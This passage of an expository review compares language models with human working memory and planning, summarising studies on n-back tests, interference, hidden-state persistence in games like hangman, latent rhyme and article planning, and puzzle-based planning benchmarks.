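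A fixed store of about three letters could not produce Llama 3.1 70B's n-back results. The model retrieved the correct letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 93% at 3-back. At 8-, 9- and 10-back, its judgements were 83%, 78% and 72% correct. Answering "different" every time would have scored 67%. When Hu and Lewis preceded the test with worked examples of every easier level, starting with 1-back, accuracy rose to 90%, 90% and 85%.

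The format helped, though, because naming the earlier letter is a small written step. When models had to recite all the most recent letters each time, even the weak ones improved greatly. Hu and Lewis point out that people would not have time to do this between letters.

Their result also does not rule out executive failures in the weaker models. A model that drifts from 2-back to 1-back is failing to hold on to a rule while an easier response competes with it, which psychologists would call a failure of executive control rather than a shortage of storage. Gemma 2 27B resembles three-year-olds who can state a new sorting rule but keep using the old one, whereas Qwen 1.5 14B seems never to have grasped the rule.

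### Finding a letter and using it

Misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation, because models that do the right task still get worse as *n* rises. Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, looked for the cause in attention itself. They trained tiny transformers on nothing but n-back, with 50 separate models for each *n*. The simplest had one layer and made one attention comparison at each position. During training, its attention gradually settled on the letter *n* places back, but the larger *n* was, the less completely it did so. They measured the spread as entropy:

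*H* = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ log *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*. A position that puts all its weight on one letter adds 0 to the sum, and a position that divides its weight equally among four letters adds 1.39. Entropy rose and accuracy fell as *n* increased. Most of the slightly larger models, which had either a second layer or more comparisons per layer, scored above 95% at every level, so the limit applied mainly to the simplest model.

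Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found the same contrast on a larger scale. A two-layer transformer can learn working memory tasks perfectly, yet a range of pretrained language models with many more layers do worse as memory load increases. The architecture therefore allows a perfect solution, but pretraining does not produce it. They attributed the failures to interference, in which the models represent several remembered items in overlapping activations and the irrelevant items disturb the answer.

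Dongyu Gong, the first author of both 2024 papers on n-back and attention, has since come to a similar view. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), Gong tested 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The test sequences included lures, which are letters that match an earlier letter at the wrong distance. The second t in the table above is a lure in a 2-back test. At 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures whose earlier copy was one place away from the correct position, and to only 4% of other non-matches. People also make most of their false alarms on lures.

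Gong checked whether models had drifted from the instructed rule by finding the rule that best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting rule differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or above. The two remaining explanations for the errors are that the model attends to the wrong letter, or that it attends to the right letter but uses the information incorrectly.

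The evidence suggests that the models' errors come more from failing to use information than from failing to retrieve it. When models missed a true match, the attention comparisons that mattered most for the task were directed elsewhere in only 16% of cases at 2-back, 7% at 3-back and 8% at 4-back. On lures, attention did go to the lure, as expected in a search for a repeated letter, but the models had also computed that letter's position. At 2-back, a probe on their activations scored a randomly chosen match above a randomly chosen lure almost every time, while the models' own preference for answering "match" was higher for the true match only 63% of the time.

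Gong followed the probe with interventions. Sharpening the most important attention comparisons raised *d′* by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the activity that identified the other letters, while sparing the correct one, raised it by 0.60. Removing a random part of the activations of the same size had no effect. In Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, the targeted removal raised *d′* from 1.60 to 3.38. The experimenter must already know the correct letter, so this intervention can only help locate the fault.

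These experiments are some of the best evidence that models make human-like errors for a reason psychologists would recognise, since interference theories of human working memory also hold that items remain available and compete when they are used. The evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters that had to answer with a single symbol, and the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested performed nearly perfectly on tasks up to 3-back.

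Enough interference still impairs retrieval in much larger models. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports tests of models with 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, which had to retrieve information as earlier, competing information accumulated. Accuracy fell linearly with the logarithm of the amount of interference, so each doubling of interference lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. The length of the text did not explain the decline.

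Another way to load working memory is to set two tasks at once, as Baddeley and Hitch did. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) mixed sums word by word into sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini became more likely to misread the odd sentences as their sensible counterparts when they also had to solve the sums, although o3-mini and o4-mini still got nearly everything right. Among 14 people, the gap in accuracy between sensible and odd sentences also widened, from 2.5 to 6.4 percentage points, but the sample was too small for a statistical test. Four other models, including GPT-4.1, did about as badly when told to ignore the sums, so the cluttered text, rather than the second task, probably caused their errors.

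### Keeping a running total

People often need to update what they hold in working memory. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in language models with short scorekeeping problems. In one problem, Leo and Carol each have 15 points. Carol gives Leo 2 points, then Leo loses 2 and then 3 more. The model had to give Leo's final score, 12, as a single number, using no more than 16 tokens.

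Hou and colleagues tested 18 models, which answered 84.9% of single additions and subtractions correctly, but only 31.7% of problems with three, five or seven changes. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, did best at 56 out of 60. Accuracy fell steeply with longer lists, and no model got more than 10% right with 50 or more changes. When the researchers instead asked for written steps and allowed 512 tokens, the models solved 88.0% of the original problems, and 12 of the 18 solved all of them.

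Writing out steps gives the model more computation and also leaves each subtotal in the text. A person tested without paper has to hold that subtotal in mind, so the version without written steps is the fairer comparison with a human test.

The restriction itself caused some failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 because it reached the 16-token limit on every problem. With the same question and a 512-token limit, it got all 60 right when Hou and colleagues counted the last number it wrote as its answer. Across all models, the longer limit and this more generous scoring by themselves raised accuracy to 51%. The rest of the improvement came from asking for written steps and a final answer on the last line. So the 31.7% reflects both weak silent updating and a habit of explaining, which developers encourage in post-training.

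Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the final answers cannot show whether a model kept a running total of Leo's score or added up the changes at the end. Either method works, because the final score is the starting score plus all the gains and losses, in any order, and the whole list remains in view. The researchers also asked for the score after the first, second or third change, and average accuracy was 53%, 36% and 30% respectively. Accuracy was much higher, about 90%, on problems that simply replaced one colour, place or status with another. Such replacement is closer to what Miyake and colleagues called updating, although the two kinds of problem also differ in other ways.

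### Choosing a number without writing it down

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that all such tests leave the necessary information in the text. They regard n-back as a test of the context window, and say that in a test of working memory proper, the information to be remembered must never appear in that window.

They asked models to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without revealing it. The conversation continued with a prepared reply that a number had been chosen, followed by a single question, such as whether the number was 4. They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model had really picked a number before the question and answered honestly, its chances of saying yes would have to satisfy

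*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1

It doesn't matter how the number is chosen. A model that always picks 7 answers yes only to 7, and does so every time, while one that picks at random answers yes to each number a tenth of the time.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they nearly always said no, whatever the number. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reached 0.64, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 1.195. Llama 3.1 8B (0.98) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) came close to the target of 1. But a sum near 1 is only a necessary condition. When Huang and colleagues changed the range for that version of GPT-4o, the sum was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20, so its good result for numbers up to 10 was a coincidence.

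In a second experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. Huang and colleagues recorded when the answers first ruled out every object on their list. This took an average of 75 questions for GPT-4o and 41 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o finished without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games.

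They attribute this to the lack of a hidden object. But in a control where they told GPT-4o at every step what the object was and supplied the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the failures must therefore have some other cause, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

The third experiment used a magic trick. The model picks four numbers, repeats them to make a list of eight, and rearranges the list as instructed. Along the way it sets one number aside, leaving a copy at the end of the list. The remaining steps remove everything except that copy, so the last number left should equal the one set aside. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B did best with 26%, and most models scored below 6%. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 attempts and o3-mini in 145. A model that tends to pick a particular number can also pass by giving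 it both times, and two-thirds of o1-mini's correct answers involved a 7.

### Hangman and the private scratchpad

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary chatbot cannot, even in principle, keep a secret word while hosting a game of hangman. Suppose the player has uncovered _ a _ e and guesses m. The correct reply is yes if the secret word is "game" and no if it is "cake", but the conversation so far is the same in both cases. A model whose only input is the conversation therefore assigns each reply the same probability in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

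The proof covers less than the title suggests because it assumes that the same conversation can be compatible with different secret words. A program that always chose "cake" would play consistently using only the public text, and so would one that derived its word from the wording of the player's first message. A language model could in principle do this too, by computing the same word again each turn or reading it from stored activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether any model does so.

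Baldelli and colleagues tested two sizes each of the reasoning models GPT-OSS and Qwen3. After four turns, they split the game into copies. In one copy they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was one of five candidates that fitted the clues, with a different candidate in each copy. To pass, the model had to say yes to the word it had revealed and no to the rest. When their reasoning was deleted after each turn, as it is in standard chat interfaces, the models passed 2% to 12% of the time. So they do not derive the same word from the conversation each time, although nothing prevents them from doing so.

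When the models could keep their earlier private reasoning, they passed 82% to 98% of the time. When the surrounding program instead made them rewrite a much shorter private note every turn, they passed 76% to 100% of the time. Four existing memory systems did not help, with scores of 0% to 14%. These systems are designed to retrieve what has been said, and the models had never stated the secret.

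A scratchpad solves the practical problem, at least in Hangman. But in a second game, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of the time even with a private note, and without one it often gave the illness away. Huang and colleagues would reply that private notes bypass the missing ability, just as owning a calculator does not make someone good at arithmetic. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also keep a phone number in mind by repeating it silently, and private reasoning is hidden from others in the same way. But silent repetition takes effort and fails when there is too much to repeat, while a note remains available without being repeated.

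When the models had to decide for themselves when to update their notes, Qwen3 32B fell from 92% to 12% in Hangman, and GPT-OSS 120B from 98% to 72%. This result is more telling about executive functions because it separates storage, which the scratchpad supplies, from control, some of which comes from the program that forces an update every turn. In Baddeley and Hitch's terms, the weaker models had a store but still needed outside help with the work of a central executive.

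Engineers can also add a memory that is not text. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes pretrained models with an added block of numbers that persists and is updated 4 to 16 times as new evidence arrives. Replacing the block's final contents with those from another problem raised the loss on the answer by 20 to 24, making the right answer about 500 million to 26 billion times less probable. Resetting the block after the first piece of evidence cut accuracy to between 35% and 44%, so the block was carrying that evidence forward. The researchers had to add this memory after pretraining, so its success is not evidence that learning to predict text produces one.

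## Planning inside the model before the words appear

A language model has trouble keeping a secret number because the number appears nowhere in the text. Planning the next line of a poem is easier because the model can work out a plan from what it has already read. If the first line ends in "light", the second could end in "night" or "sight". The model might choose one of these words before it starts the line and write towards it, or write most of the line first and look for a rhyme near the end. The first would be latent planning, which is planning that a model does in its internal activity without writing it out.

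### Probes that predict the answer

The pretraining loss scores each prediction separately, which has encouraged the view that models consider only the next token. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, challenged this view with probes. They gave prompts to the instruction-tuned and base versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and then let it answer. A probe, in this case a small neural network, had to predict one of six properties of the answer from those activations:

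- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
- the animal that the model introduced into a story
- the option it chose in a multiple-choice question, after first giving an explanation
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question was correct
- whether it judged a factual statement correctly

The rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.80 to 0.85 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.41 to 0.64 in the base models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe put all the answers in the right order. For the number of steps, the correlation was 0.67 to 0.82 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.63 to 0.84 in the base models. The probes beat chance on the other four properties in both kinds of model. The length probes did worse on a new collection of prompts, where the correlations for instruction-tuned models fell to between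 0.47 and 0.64.

A probe can achieve some of this success by detecting what kind of request the model received, even if the model has no plan. For example, a request for an essay gets a longer answer than a request for the capital of France, and a hard medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. The animal and the multiple-choice option are better evidence of planning because the model has to choose them. Dong and colleagues also tried to keep the first words of a response from revealing the choice by asking for an explanation before the answer and leaving out stories in which the animal appeared in the first two words.

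Unlike people, who can usually describe their plans, the models had little access to this information themselves. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates were almost unrelated to the actual lengths, and the instruction-tuned models' estimates were only slightly better.

### Information that a model may not use

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that output can be predictable without being planned. Suppose a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When it has reached 2, a probe could predict that 10 will come four numbers later, but the model only has to add 2 each time and never needs to represent 10 in advance.

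Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and several Qwen-3 models. In Llama, a probe could again predict the animal fairly well. They then took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals and, in every layer, replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token with those from the second prompt. If these activations had determined the choice, the model should have switched to the second animal. Every model they tested this way switched less than 10% of the time and kept the original animal more than 70% of the time.

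The rest of the first prompt was still there, so the models could have worked out the original animal again from the story. A choice spread over several positions would also have survived the replacement. Even so, the information the probe found did not determine the animal by itself. The sentences also did not seem to prepare for a particular animal. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but "a small, curious" could just as well describe a squirrel.

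Dong and colleagues show that a model's activations contain clues to much of its answer before it begins writing. A plan would require such clues, but they can also be present without one. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the clues influence what the model writes.

### Preparing early or reusing earlier work

A model may use earlier activations later without having computed them for that purpose. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two possibilities, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with a later prediction, even though it is useless for the current one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes something for the current prediction that also happens to be useful later.

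Ordinary training can produce pre-caching even though the loss scores one token at a time. Later positions use the activations of earlier ones through attention, so an error at a later position also leads to adjustments in how the model processes earlier text. If *ℓ*ⱼ is the loss at position *j* and *θ*ᵢ stands for the parameters as the model uses them at position *i*, the training signal for position *i* is

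∂*ℓ*ᵢ/∂*θ*ᵢ + Σ ∂*ℓ*ⱼ/∂*θ*ᵢ, summed over all later positions *j* > *i*

The first term improves the current prediction and the sum improves later ones. Wu and colleagues trained models without the sum, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still use its earlier activations, but training doesn't adjust those activations to help later predictions. Its extra loss compared with an ordinary model therefore measures how much pre-caching helps.

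The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation helps. The model received a series of random numbers and usually had to return the current one, but occasionally had to return the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is easier than calculating ten at once, but the result has no use until the sum is needed. Ordinary two-layer transformers still learned to calculate the sines in advance, even when the sum was needed only 1% of the time. Their loss in that case was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for always answering zero.

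The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. A 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text, although its training did not reward preparing for later tokens. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly rely on breadcrumbs and that larger ones do more pre-caching.

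Pre-caching differs from planning, however. A model that stores a sine for later has prepared something without choosing a goal. Conversely, planning can help with the current prediction. A model about to write "a" or "an" will predict the article better if it already represents the noun that follows, so even myopic training would reward representing it early.

### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen propose a stricter definition. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or idea that meets two conditions:

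1. The representation causes the model to produce that word or idea at least two tokens later. They call this forward planning.
2. The representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit. They call this backward planning, because the model works back from its goal.

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition, but probably not the second, because the model can predict "is" without representing the city that comes next.

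The second condition matters most for a comparison with executive functions because it ties the model's present steps to a later goal. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar but weaker condition, in which suppressing the representation must change the next word and at least one other word before the planned one. The change need not make those words fit the planned word any better or worse, so a disturbance that merely sends the sentence in another direction could also meet it.

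### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the simplest case in which a later word determines an earlier one. They gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", preceded by a completed example about another noun. The correct continuation is "an accountant", so a model needs some idea of the noun before it writes the article. Of the 458 nouns, 353 took "a" and 105 took "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so the informative cases are those that need "an".

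To find out what the models were doing, the researchers used transcoders. The numbers inside a feed-forward network are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate one feed-forward network by means of a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero at any one time:

*z* = *f*(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

output ≈ *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

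Here *h* is the input to the feed-forward network, the *W*s and *b*s are values the transcoder learns, and *f* sets negative numbers to zero. The list *z* has 163,840 entries, called features. Since few are active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely.

They then trace a feature circuit, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output. In Qwen-3 14B, the description of the job activated features for "accountant". These features activated others that made the model more likely to write "an". The calculation treats the model's attention weights as fixed, so it misses any influence a feature has on where the model attends.

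Interventions confirmed the main steps. When Hanna and Ameisen set the noun features to zero on items that a model had answered correctly, the model became less likely to write "an" where "an" was correct. When they multiplied the same features by five on items that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. These interventions made little difference where the answer was "a", which the models favoured anyway.

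A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. The researchers tested this by changing the noun features while holding all the others at their original values. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the noun features did harm about as often as it helped, so these features worked largely through intermediate steps. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is less plausible in a second task, where a model read, for example, that there were 5 dogs and 4 of them left, and had to continue "Now there" with "is 1" rather than "are 1". Intervening on the number features also worked in this task.

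| Qwen-3 model | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when one animal remains | Noun features active on items that need "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | never | rarely | few |
| 4B | sometimes | slightly less often than chance | many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 8B | more often than 4B | always | many when right, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | over 80% of the time | always | many, whether right or wrong |

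The smaller models wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog", so they could calculate the number but did not use it in time to choose the verb. The 4B and 8B models had part of the necessary mechanism, since boosting their noun features made them write "an" more often.

Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no Qwen-3 model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and interventions had little effect. Chinese requires a measure word before many nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When the researchers replaced the features for one noun with those for another, the models switched to the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases, although this test used only ten sentences.

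### Rhyming without writing towards the rhyme

The accountant example only requires planning one word past the article. In a rhyming couplet, a plan can span a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines and the smaller models complete the couplets. Qwen-3 14B produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted as a rhyme.

The circuits showed that the larger models generated most of the second line with little dependence on how it would end. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where the model had represented the rhyme sound, and the model then found a word with that sound.

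To test whether the rhyme influenced the rest of the second line, the researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and added those for another. The 8B and 14B models then rhymed with the new sound about 40% of the time, so the first condition held. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random variation would explain.

However, although the models planned forward to the new rhyme, they hardly planned backward from it to choose the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one and asked the model to supply the missing word, while still steering it towards the new sound. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both lines. If it had chosen the earlier words in the altered line to fit the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often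 there.

The models showed a few signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that fit the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only about 10% of attempts produced the intended word in a coherent sentence adapted to it.

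Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines ending in one rhyme and lines ending in another. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. When they pushed Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" towards "-ight", a second line that had read "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

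To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance, even though there was no longer anything to rhyme with, so something in the wording of the second line must have favoured that ending. In most models, lines written while the model was being pushed towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme nearly as reliably. They found a similar effect in answers to questions, where pushing a model towards another noun also changed its choice between "a" and "an".

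The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. "Bathed in a golden" leads naturally to "light", but a model could write those words after selecting "light" only a few tokens earlier, so the fill-in test cannot show when the ending was selected. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads (the parallel comparisons within a layer) that attend to the end of the first line. These heads mattered only at certain points, usually towards the end of the second line. That timing is compatible with the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen found. Both studies also found weaker planning in smaller models.

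### The rabbit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the best-known example of planning across a whole line, from 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

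When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing both the last word and the words leading up to it. They also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model ended the line with the word they had chosen. These results meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions over a distance of several words.

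Several things could explain why Qwen-3 did so much worse. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a more capable model. The tools also differed. The Anthropic team used a more elaborate kind of transcoder that found features for whole words, while Hanna and Ameisen searched for features that represented sounds and acknowledge that their search missed some. Even in Claude, the Anthropic team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model did not always plan. Maar and colleagues point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which outside researchers cannot check.

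### Larger open models

If size were the main reason for the difference, larger open models should behave like Claude. Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in *Where's the Plan?* on 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes at the next token, so the line break held unusually useful information about the rhyme.

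They then checked whether the models used it. They ran each model on two versions of a first line, ending for example in "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at the line break from the second run into the first. If the model had stored its choice of rhyme there, it should now rhyme with "fear". The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at once:

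| Model | Replacement at the last word of the first line | Replacement at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break for the rhyme. In its early layers, the rhyme depended on the last word of the first line, but from about layer 30 it depended on the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads. The other 13 models relied on the last word of the first line, even when a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break. With probing alone, the largest models would all have appeared to work the same way.

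Size therefore does not fully explain the difference. Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but did not use the line break in this way, while Maar and colleagues found that the much smaller Gemma 2 9B did. The design or training of the Gemma models may matter, but neither study identifies a specific cause.

The experiment also does not show whether the second condition holds. Ma and Rui measured which rhyme a model produced but did not test whether the words before it led up to that rhyme. They used only five pairs of lines. A model that does not use the line break might still plan by using the last word of the first line as it writes. Replacing the activations at that word cannot show whether it does, because this changes the model's information about what it has to rhyme with. All of these models are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so their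 failures do not show what current models cannot do.

### How close this comes to human planning

People also choose words ahead of time, and linguists have studied for decades how they do this. Anyone who says "an accountant" must know something about the noun before saying "an", because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word. Qwen-3 14B does something similar for the same reason.

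Fluent speakers, though, are so well practised at choosing the right article that they need little executive control to do it. The same choice is therefore weak evidence of an executive function in a model that has seen the pattern many times in training.

The comparison is closer in one respect. An item that requires "an" resembles an incongruent trial, because the model must depart from its habitual response, the much more common "a". The noun features mattered mainly on these items. The interventions do not show that the model suppresses "a", but if holding a goal firmly is enough to make the right response prevail over the habitual one, people need not suppress anything either.

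The rabbit example looks more like deliberate composition. Claude had two candidate rhymes available before it began the line, and when the researchers suppressed the first, it used the other, as a poet who gets stuck might. But because the researchers removed the first choice, the experiment does not show whether the model would notice by itself that a line was going badly and abandon its plan.

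Human planning is also general. A person can use the same ability to arrange a journey or solve the Tower of Hanoi, whereas the mechanisms in these models seem tied to particular tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for choosing articles and writing couplets, and concluded that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with whatever reduces the training loss most. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the model answered questions. The circuits often have a similar layout, in which features for the planned word activate others that adjust the words before it, but a shared layout falls well short of a single ability that a model can apply to any goal.

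The plans are also simple. Each has one target, usually no more than a line away, and these experiments don't require the model to set intermediate goals. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi requires a stack of such goals. Puzzles with many dependent steps test that kind of planning more directly than rhymes do.

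## Planning written out in steps

In computer science, a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. A robot hand, for example, can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing lies on top of that block. If *s*₀ is the starting state and each action *a*ᵢ turns state *s*ᵢ₋₁ into *s*ᵢ, a plan of *n* actions is valid when

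*s*ᵢ₋₁ satisfies the preconditions of *a*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*, and *s*ₙ satisfies the goal

A program can check whether a written plan is valid, so nobody has to judge the plan by how sensible it sounds. But the check covers only the result, and a model can produce a valid plan either by looking ahead to the goal or by following a procedure it has learned for that kind of problem.

### The failures of 2023

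Models did poorly on the first systematic tests of planning. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested whether eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 1 and LLaMA-13B, form cognitive maps, which are internal representations of how places or things are connected. In one problem, room 1 leads through room 3 to 10 dollars in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to 50 dollars in room 6. Then the doors change so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5, which makes room 1 a better first choice than room 2. The problems came from experiments in which people had viewed videos or pictures, so the text versions were unlikely to be in the training data.

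GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. It did worst on networks with dense clusters of rooms. At the least random setting, it failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path to a room one cluster away. It used doors that did not exist or went round in circles, although it could correctly list which rooms were connected. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models retrieved routes already laid out in the text and could not assemble new ones. They had no human results for the text versions, so the scores do not show how far the models fell short of people.

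In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested both people and language models. Their main task was Blocksworld, which requires a plan for moving three to five coloured blocks into a given arrangement. Given no worked example, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems. Of 50 people who each received one of these problems, 39 produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were as short as possible.

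Valmeekam and colleagues then disguised the task, as Vazquez had done with the Tower of Hanoi, without changing its rules. "Pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". GPT-4 now solved 1 of 600 problems, and none when the names were random strings. Adding a worked example that explained every step raised the score on the "attack" and "feast" version to only 54. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any success the model had came from matching familiar patterns, because a model that was reasoning should still solve the problems after the names changed.

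The drop shows that GPT-4 depended on what the words meant. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 differs from people, because people were tested only on the ordinary version. Someone who had to remember that "feast" means lifting one block off another would probably make more mistakes too. Classical planners, which are programs that search for a valid sequence of actions, are unaffected because they don't use the meanings of names.

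Reasoning models still have this weakness, though to a lesser degree. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, OpenAI's o1 models solved 42% of the problems with misleading names when given an example, and 37% of those with random names when given none. A classical planner solved all of them.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported a different kind of failure. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

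- the Tower of Hanoi
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row change sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there
- Blocks World, a version of the block-stacking task

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. It also tested o3-mini. Most models had up to 64,000 tokens for each answer. On the easiest puzzles the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and at medium sizes the reasoning models were ahead. Beyond a certain size, both kinds of model scored close to zero.

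The reasoning models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, which take at least 127 or 255 moves. They began to fail at Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and at River Crossing with only three pairs (11 moves). Near these sizes the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, accuracy collapsed at about the same size as before. They took these results as a sign that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving abilities.

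In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. One objection was plainly correct. The models received a zero for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs, which is impossible with a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but their main result did not change because the models had already failed at three pairs.

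The second objection was that full solutions for 13 or more disks exceed the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before this point, and suggests that the models cut their answers short, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may have happened in some cases, but a model that only stopped early would leave a correct but unfinished list, and Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255.

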